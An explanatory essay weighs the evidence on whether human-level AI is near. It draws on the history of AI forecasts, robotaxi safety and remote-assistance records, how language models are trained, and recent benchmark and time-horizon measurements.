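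In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to grow into a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. That expectation was a clear case of the first-step fallacy, since the perceptron could only learn to sort simple patterns.

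The simplest kind multiplies each input by an adjustable number, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *t*. Suppose it has to answer yes when exactly one of two dots is lit, and call the adjustable numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂. Either dot alone must produce a yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. When neither is lit the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* can't be negative. But then:

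*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*

The perceptron will therefore also answer yes when both dots are lit, which is wrong. No amount of training will help.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one dot is lit, another can detect that both are, and a final unit can answer yes when only the first condition is true. In their 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons, Marvin Minsky and Papert analysed networks with a single layer. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that Minsky and Papert also gave an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be "sterile", though they called it an important problem to investigate. Hardly anyone investigated it. Rosenblatt's money ran out, and by 1970 only a few poorly funded researchers still worked on neural networks.

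Networks with many layers can now hold conversations, interpret images and write text. So Papert, who had criticised Dreyfus for drawing large conclusions from the failures of simple programs, helped to persuade a generation of researchers to do the same with simple networks. In his defence, nobody in 1969 had the data or the computers to show what networks with many layers could do. The Navy's reasoning was bad, yet the perceptron did lead to today's networks, and for about forty years there was no easy way to tell whether it would.

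### How good are the forecasts?

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have often misjudged what machines would do. Mitchell collects several of the optimistic forecasts in this table, from Simon, Minsky, Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory) and Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind).

| Who | Year | Forecast or judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion forty years later |
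| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not do so by 1980 |
| Shannon | 1961 | Something close to the robots of science fiction will exist in 10 or 15 years | It did not exist by 1976 |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers can't translate natural languages, and can make only limited progress at chess and Go | They now translate well and beat the best players of both games |
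| Minsky | 1967 | Researchers will have substantially solved the problem of creating AI within a generation | Funding and confidence collapsed about twenty years later |
| Minsky and Papert | 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons is probably useless | Networks with many layers dominate the field |
| Legg | 2008 | AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s | Researchers disagree about whether it has |
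| Marcus | 2017 | AI may be making no real progress in understanding language | Within six years, millions of people were using chatbots |

Some of the sceptics deserve more credit than the table shows. Dreyfus said that people learn to translate or recognise varied patterns from examples, without following rules, and he doubted that anyone could write down rules for doing so. Engineers eventually succeeded with machines that learn from examples, though Dreyfus wrongly thought that a digital computer could not learn this way.

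Marcus's doubts about language were also reasonable in 2017. His daughter, not yet three, gave him a picture she had made, and he suggested putting it in her mother's wardrobe. She said her mother wouldn't see it until she opened the door. When Marcus asked Apple's assistant Siri what happens when you put artwork in a wardrobe, it returned a web page about breaking artworks. A current chatbot would answer the question easily, though Marcus could still object that it reaches its answer by a very different process.

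A list like this can easily be biased towards the mistakes its author remembers. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a more systematic approach in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysing 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive. They found that expert forecasts contradicted one another a great deal and looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast.

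Twenty years is convenient for a forecast because it is near enough to interest research funders but far enough away that the forecaster will seldom have to answer for it. Such forecasts are a cliché, but they can still come true, as Legg's may have.

Recent evidence also suggests error in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts from AI experts and people with good forecasting records. In 2026 it reported that recent results on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This comparison is more careful than one based on a few remembered quotations, because the experts gave their estimates before the results were in. But Mitchell's warning about the names of tests applies to benchmarks too. An expert could greatly underestimate next year's scores and still be right, or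 even too optimistic, about when a machine will match people at everything.

Optimists have mostly been wrong about how soon the whole goal would be reached, as carmakers were about driverless cars by 2020, while sceptics have mostly been wrong about particular tasks. Either mistake can come from assuming that a particular task, such as playing excellent chess, requires general intelligence. Someone who assumes this will expect general intelligence to follow once a program plays chess well. If they think general intelligence is far away, they will expect no program to play well for a long time. Simon's hopes and Dreyfus's doubts both seem to have depended on a similar assumption.

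The early optimists underestimated the difficulty. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said at the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop that "AI was harder than we thought." Their mistake supports the complexity objection as a judgement about the 1960s, but it is weaker evidence that human-level intelligence is still far off. People who claim that it is far off also have to judge the remaining difficulty, and nobody on either side has a record of doing this well.

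## What do self-driving cars show about general intelligence?

Companies promised driverless cars years too early, and some of the critics who expected the delay then wrongly predicted that the whole industry would fail. The record is easier to check than most in AI, because people made dated forecasts, regulators collect crash reports, and anyone can see which cities have the cars. But people have drawn opposite conclusions about general intelligence from much the same record.

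### How a robotaxi works

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond and has to travel both ways, so for a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds:

distance = 0.3 × 200 / 2 = 30 metres

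Radar does much the same with radio waves, which get through fog better, and it also measures speed. Tesla's cars rely on cameras instead of lidar.

Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map. Its staff drive through a district in advance and record the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights. The software locates the car to within a few centimetres by matching the lidar readings to the map.

Neural networks then label the things around the car and predict what each will do. Suppose a cyclist ahead is coming up behind a parked van. The software might estimate a 90% chance that she pulls out and a 10% chance that she stops. It scores many possible paths for the car over the next few seconds for safety and progress. Overtaking now would be safe only if she stops, so it chooses a path that stays behind her. It repeats this several times a second, so it can change the plan if she stops.

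The company also limits where the cars go. Engineers call a car Level 4 if it needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 if it can drive on any road a person could. All of today's robotaxis are Level 4 at best.

Finally, when a situation is unclear, the software can send people in offices a question with pictures from the car's cameras. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff don't watch the cars continuously or steer them, and that the software can reject their advice. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

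### The million cars of 2020

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post from May 2019, Brooks quotes some of the forecasts. Elon Musk had just told Tesla's investors that a million of its cars would be on the road in 2020 with hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". In 2015 he had promised complete autonomy by 2017. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would never need a driving licence.

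Brooks predicted that at the end of 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying the paying public without a safety driver, and he was right. Tesla did not open its robotaxi service until June 2025, and at first it put an employee in every car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

By late 2026 Waymo had a real business. It was operating in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator figures to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in the state that quarter, and the company had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that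 summer.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a pod with two facing benches and no steering wheel. The company has given free rides in parts of Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. Paid rides in Las Vegas could start on 10 August 2026 at the earliest, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026).

Tesla has grown quickly from a small base. Its service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slow roads, and its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area they still carry a safety driver. In November Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying public passengers around Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel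 and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). On 2 December Tesla enlarged its Austin zone to 690 square miles, which Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) puts at 4.6 times the size of Waymo's. But a large zone is of limited use without enough cars to serve it, and in June Tesla had roughly 50 in the city while Waymo had more than 250, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

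Tesla once predicted a million cars that would need no attention from their drivers. It now says customers' own cars may be able to drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones.

In 2019 Brooks said that a vehicle counts as an autonomous taxi only if it has no safety driver, ordinary people can use it, and it goes anywhere a normal taxi goes. Waymo now meets the first two conditions in its cities, but nobody meets the third.

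### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo gives these rates, which count crashes whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same cities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
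| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo did these calculations itself, and some of its choices affect the result. It raises the human injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The human rates exclude freeways and give extra weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This weighting is reasonable but depends on a statistical model. The crash reports are public, so other researchers can check the count.

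*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed earlier version of the comparison, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The results have held up over nearly five times the distance, and the differences are too big for any single choice of method to explain.

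The evidence on Tesla is much thinner. In their first months of service, from July to November 2025, its robotaxis had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, although every car had a human monitor. Origo's *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető autók!* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, calls this about four times the human rate but doesn't say who calculated the figure. In one of the nine crashes, a car backed into something at 6 miles per hour, and human drivers often don't report that kind of bump.

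Tesla has since claimed that its unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles by July 2026 with no notable incidents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). At the human rate in Waymo's table, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in four. So this record is encouraging but doesn't show that the cars are safer than people.

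Constant attention probably explains much of the safety record of Waymo's cars. Alcohol, phones and fatigue don't affect the software, and the sensors cover every direction at once. The cars' biggest advantage is at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes and average drivers would have had 404. The cars are much safer than most drivers, but this is little evidence that they understand more about the world.

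### How much do people help?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that around half of the staff work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The number of staff doesn't show how often they help. Senator Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their staff help, and all refused to say. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles. That count may leave out questions that staff answered while a car was moving.

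The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks it is pointless to ask whether robotaxis have remote drivers, because all of them do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he says what matters is whether the car and its helper are safe together. That is the right question for a passenger, but learning about machine intelligence from the cars also requires knowing how much of the work the helper does, and Waymo's crash rates don't separate the car's contribution from the helper's. Helpers can also make things worse. According to federal investigators cited by Markey's office, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote staff member gave the car wrong information.

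### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco began in the late morning and had spread across much of the city by nightfall. Traffic lights went dark. Local rules tell drivers to treat a junction with dead lights as if it had a stop sign at every entrance, and people who don't know the rule tend to do this anyway. Waymo's cars stopped and stayed where they were, and soon enough of them had stopped to block busy junctions.

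*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the explanation that Waymo published three days later. The software had the rule about dark traffic lights, and the cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. This precaution dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo suspended the service and instructed the cars to pull over.

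A queue like this can build up fast. Suppose 20 people are on duty and each needs a minute to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 30 a minute come in, the queue grows by ten every minute, and a car that joins it after an hour will stand in the road for half an hour. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo hasn't said how many people were working that day.

The software could handle the junctions themselves. But a taxi driver who has passed three dark traffic lights and a row of dark shops knows there is a power cut, and doesn't need to ask about the fourth light. Each car's request may have been sensible on its own, but the cars failed together because they all had the same software. Waymo's remedy was to send the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could go ahead more decisively. Its engineers thus supplied the conclusion that the taxi driver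 would have drawn. This is a small example of what Wheeler and Dreyfus meant about relevance, although the fix was fairly easy once somebody had noticed the problem.

Brooks also points out how much the service depends on people. For example, Waymo pays workers around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open. He wonders what would happen after an earthquake, when those workers would have problems of their own.

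### Two opposite conclusions

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT, expected driverless cars to succeed but didn't think they were bringing human intelligence closer. MIT Technology Review reported that at a conference in 2017 he named AlphaGo and the autonomous car as the two main successes of AI, and said the cars would soon be "quite autonomous". But he said that nobody could make a general intelligence by "gluing together" programs that play games or sort pictures. To think otherwise would be an example of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Poggio said all this before the cars worked, so nobody can accuse him of changing the test after machines had passed it.

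Brooks argued from failure. His reasoning in 2019 goes like this:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence could drive as well as a person.
2. No machine will be able to drive on any road as a person does for another 30 to 50 years.
3. So human-level intelligence is at least 30 to 50 years away.

He took the estimate of 30 to 50 years from Urmson, whom he trusted because Urmson had spent more than a decade building the cars and had every reason to be hopeful. He thought driving was a very low bound, so AGI would probably take much longer. In a survey of 18 AI researchers, he had guessed the year 2200. Several readers thought he was saying that cars need general intelligence, and he had to correct them.

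The argument is valid, but the second step is doubtful. One of Brooks's readers quoted to him another interview from 2019, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and said they would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was that far away. The reader's interpretation, that Urmson was describing gradual adoption, seems more natural, because people replace their cars slowly. A long phase-in would also depend mostly on factories, permits and prices, so it is a poor guide to how long the software will take.

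The second step also has a subtler problem. Urmson was presumably forecasting what engineers would achieve by working on cars. If somebody built AGI in 2035, it could finish that work or do the driving itself, and his forecast would be wrong. So nobody can be sure of the second step unless they are already fairly sure that AGI won't come first, which is what the argument is meant to show.

Marcus makes a similar argument to Brooks's in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, written just after Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, revealed how much its cars depended on remote staff. He called this semi-autonomy and said it had nothing to do with AGI. But he also wrote that if true self-driving was still this hard after more than $100 billion and huge amounts of data, hopes of reaching AGI soon were "likely wildly unrealistic".

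Cruise had more support staff than vehicles, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Marcus expected people to look back on the whole industry as an "epic fail", though he allowed that Waymo was probably better than Cruise. His prediction doesn't fit Waymo, which operates in 14 cities.

### Was it intelligence that held the cars back?

A supporter of the engineering argument can reply that the delay had other causes. Cameras struggle with glare and dirt, and good lidar used to be very expensive. The law has also slowed things down, and some of its requirements apply however intelligent the software is. According to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*, Zoox needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides because its pods lack required features such as side mirrors.

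The reply about sensors is weaker when a car needs help from a remote operator. The operator sees only what the cameras send, and can often tell at once what to do. In those cases, the sensors supplied enough information but the software failed to use it.

Reliability is a better explanation. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in the cities where it operates have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or about once every 26 years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year. A self-driving car can perform very well on a 20-mile test drive and still be thousands of times more dangerous than a human driver.

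Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI until 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the product was very close. He now calls the work that followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

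Brooks mentions that in 2019 Uber was aiming for one intervention by a safety driver every 13 miles, and was well short of it. Going from one serious mistake in 13 miles to one in 265,000 is a 20,000-fold improvement, or a little over four nines. At the pace Karpathy remembers, about two years a nine, that would take eight or nine years. The comparison is rough, since most interventions don't prevent an injury, but it shows how a field can make steady progress for years while the public sees only broken promises. The first demonstrations were much earlier. At a 1987 conference Brooks attended, Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself along a German autobahn at 90 kilometres per hour.

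If Karpathy is right, the delay in self-driving cars is weaker evidence about AGI than Brooks and Marcus suppose, because many mental tasks don't need such high reliability. A bad paragraph, unlike a collision, can be corrected. But Karpathy thinks some other work, including much programming, is more like driving in this respect.

The reply only partly answers Brooks. He told a reader that edge cases, or unusual situations, were delaying the cars. People drive very reliably partly because they can understand things they have never seen before, such as a man in a chicken costume directing traffic. They also learn to drive with far less practice than any of these systems. Reliability on the road is therefore, to some extent, a test of general intelligence.

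### Why failure would tell us more than success

Poggio and Brooks can both be right. Passing an eye test is very weak evidence that someone will become a pilot, but failing it is strong evidence that they won't. Driving might be a similar test of general intelligence in machines.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. They think working robotaxis are 95% likely if AGI is near and 80% likely if it isn't, since engineers may well manage driving without general intelligence.

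| | AGI is near | AGI is not near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis work | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.560 | 0.845 |
| Robotaxis don't work | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.140 | 0.155 |

If the robotaxis work, this person's probability that AGI is near rises four points to 0.285 / 0.845, or about 34%. If they don't, it falls twenty points to 0.015 / 0.155, or about 10%. Success changes the estimate less because this person already expected it, with a probability of 84.5%.

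The reply about sensors, law and reliability implies that 95% is too high, because these problems could hold up the cars even if AGI were near. If the figure is 85%, the cars' failure lowers the chance that AGI is near only to about 24%.

In 2019 self-driving cars were late, which is weaker evidence than if they had failed. Anyone who cut their estimate to 10% because there were no robotaxis in 2020 should have raised it again when Waymo's service spread, but not far above 30%. They could reasonably have raised it by somewhat less, because the cars still work only in limited areas and with human help.

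### Do the cars run on general-purpose models?

The 80% figure assumes that engineers can build a system specifically for driving. Success would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near if a model that also writes letters and solves equations drove well with little extra training. Suppose that would be only 30% likely if AGI were not near. With the other numbers unchanged, such a success would raise the chance that AGI is near from 30% to about 58%.

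The cars are some way from this. In October 2024 researchers at Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. It could handle only a few camera images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which one part quickly combines the sensor data, while another, trained with Gemini, helps to interpret unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo trains the system heavily on its own driving data, but general knowledge now helps somewhat in just the kind of situation that Brooks and Marcus worry about.

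Gemini can't explain most of Waymo's success, because the company was already running driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released the model.

In 2024 Tesla replaced much of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network that learns from video of people driving. Teslarati reports that the next major version will have roughly ten times as many parameters. The method is general, and it supports Sutton's view that learning and computing power can replace rules that people write. But the network learns only to drive, so it is still a narrow system.

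### Voice assistants and household robots

Voice assistants were once evidence only of progress on specific tasks, but they now also provide some evidence about general intelligence. When someone asked an early version of Amazon's Alexa to set a timer for ten minutes, the software sorted the request into one of a list of types and picked out the number. Engineers had to add each new type of request, and selling millions more speakers didn't make the software any better at conversation. In 2025 Amazon began replacing this system with one built on large language models. The new Alexa can set the timer and also discuss whether ten minutes is long enough to boil an egg. Its sales are still a poor measure of its intelligence, and the range of things it can discuss is a better one.

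Household robots are at a much earlier stage. Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, notes that one company's chief executive expects them in 10% of American homes by 2030. He says that people remotely operate the robots when these companies show them handling objects in front of an audience, and that the companies plan to do the same in customers' homes. He expects the dexterity of robots on the market to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands until after 2036. If he is right, whether this suggests that AGI is at least as far off, as in his argument about cars, depends on whether the robots are limited by their hands or their programs. Remote operation can help test this. If a person operating the robot still can't fold a shirt, the hands are the problem, and a better program won't help much. If the person folds it easily and the program can't, the machine lacks something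 the person has.

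## Were language models built without understanding the mind?

Unlike a robotaxi, which does one job, a language model can explain a joke, plan a holiday and find the mistake in a proof. If engineers built these models without knowing how people do such things, the models are the best test so far of the claim that nobody can build human-level intelligence without first understanding the mind.

### How engineers train a language model

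Engineers start with an enormous collection of text, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads part of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the passage begins "The guest said it was cold, so the host shut the", and the next word is "window". If the network gave "window" a probability of 5%, the size of its mistake is:

loss = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0

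Back-propagation then adjusts the network's numbers slightly, as it did with the receipts, to make "window" more likely after words like these. If the probability later reaches 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5. Engineers repeat this for trillions of tokens.

The formula contains nothing about hosts or draughts. A network predicts text better if it has learned something about both, but the engineers don't have to know what it has learned, or how a host decides what to do when a guest is cold.

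At this stage the network only continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. So engineers train it further on good answers that people have written and on people's choices between pairs of answers. These people don't need a theory of their own judgement, since they can prefer one answer without being able to say what makes an answer good.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, and a program finds that four have the right answer. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with the average:

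advantage = score − average score

A right answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to know how mathematicians get their ideas, as long as somebody can check the answer. But reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

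### What did psychology contribute?

The formula for the advantage is almost the same as Rescorla and Wagner's formula for the prediction error, with the average score in place of the reward the monkey expected. The formulas are similar because Sutton and Barto's work on reinforcement learning grew out of research on how animals learn. That research goes back to the 1890s, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by pressing or pulling something, and concluded that animals tend to repeat whatever has brought them satisfaction.

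Neural networks have a similar history. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of the neuron in 1943. Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, was a psychologist, as was David Rumelhart, one of the three researchers who popularized back-propagation in 1986.

Even next-word prediction has a history in cognitive science. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences made from a vocabulary of 29 words. He didn't tell it about parts of speech, but its internal activity came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects. Elman wanted to know how people might learn the structure of language. Engineers now use much the same task, with far more text and computing power, to make chatbots.

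Attention is a more doubtful debt. It is the central mechanism of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. Take the sentence "The guest put down the suitcase because it was heavy." When the network processes "it", it calculates a score for each earlier word and turns the scores into weights:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the words

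If "suitcase" scores 3 and "guest" scores 1, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 88% and 12%. The network then mixes information from the words in those proportions. It learns how to score words during training, so nobody has to write a rule about what "it" refers to.

Some early work on attention in neural networks did borrow from psychology. In 2014, researchers at DeepMind built a network that looked at one small patch of a picture after another, as an eye does. By 2017, when the transformer was introduced, the mechanism owed less to psychology than its name did. Psychologists think of attention as a limit, because someone who follows one conversation at a party misses most of the others. A transformer can calculate a weight for every word in its input.

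Dietrich and colleagues could fairly say that engineers would not have had these ideas without a science of the mind. But the ideas fall far short of a theory of the mind, and some, such as the 1943 model of the neuron, describe the brain poorly. Engineers kept them because they worked. An inaccurate idea about the brain can still suggest a useful design, just as the Wright brothers got a glider into the air with the wrong value for air pressure.

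The builders of language models probably relied most on the people who wrote the training text. Someone can train a network on a billion explanations without a theory of explanation, but only because people who could explain things wrote them.

### What can the models do now?

AI has improved fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections explain little of this rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, a perfect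 system could have scored nearly 60% in 2025.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model will complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour ones.

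In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the horizon at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

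*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to how hard they are for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about three of those doublings fell in this easier range.

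The estimates of how long people take on the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to LessWrong, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be 7 or 37 hours. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it did.

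METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff thought none of the tests were useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

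An independent trial by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar weakness. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though a further run on one of them with another company's model had a similar result.

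Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks overstate how well AI does even technical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier than METR's. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than people had predicted by extending METR's chart.

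The models are nevertheless useful enough to speed up the development of their successors. After examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. But METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public report, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people still direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants.

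Models therefore do best where engineers can write a program to check the answer, and much worse where success depends on judgement. This is the most specific support for the complexity objection from current systems. Engineers can't write a program to reward good research questions if nobody can say what makes a question worth asking. They might still be able to reward such questions by collecting experts' ratings or waiting to see which questions produce useful results, but either method would be far slower than checking a sum.

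### The claim in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence, which they informally define as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within each area.

Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They also say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence,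 without looking inside their heads.

They also argue that critics demand things that intelligence doesn't need. They think a model does not need to move, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor do they think it needs goals of its own, because we would call an oracle intelligent even if it only answered questions.

Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) found weaknesses in this argument. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then accuse their critics of human-centred bias for mentioning that people can control a body. Their phrase "almost all" allows some exceptions, but moving around and handling objects is a large part of what people do with their minds.

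The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a table listing a reply to every possible message could be used to carry on a conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build such a table but says this does not affect the principle.

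He is right that giving good answers does not make something intelligent by definition. But good answers can still be evidence of intelligence, and the size of the table affects how strong that evidence is. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers cannot have stored a reply to each of 10⁴⁰⁰ messages, so when it answers a new question well, it must be using a method that needs less storage than a lookup table. People disagree about whether that counts as intelligence.

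Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks we already know what language models are doing. Engineers designed them to predict tokens, and he considers this enough to explain what they do. By contrast, he says, we have to explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because nobody fully understands how human minds work.

His argument seems to have the odd implication that people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely. We can also know what a network was trained to do without knowing how it does it. Saying that it predicts tokens explains little about how it produces a correct proof, just as saying that evolution favoured survival explains little about how Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem.

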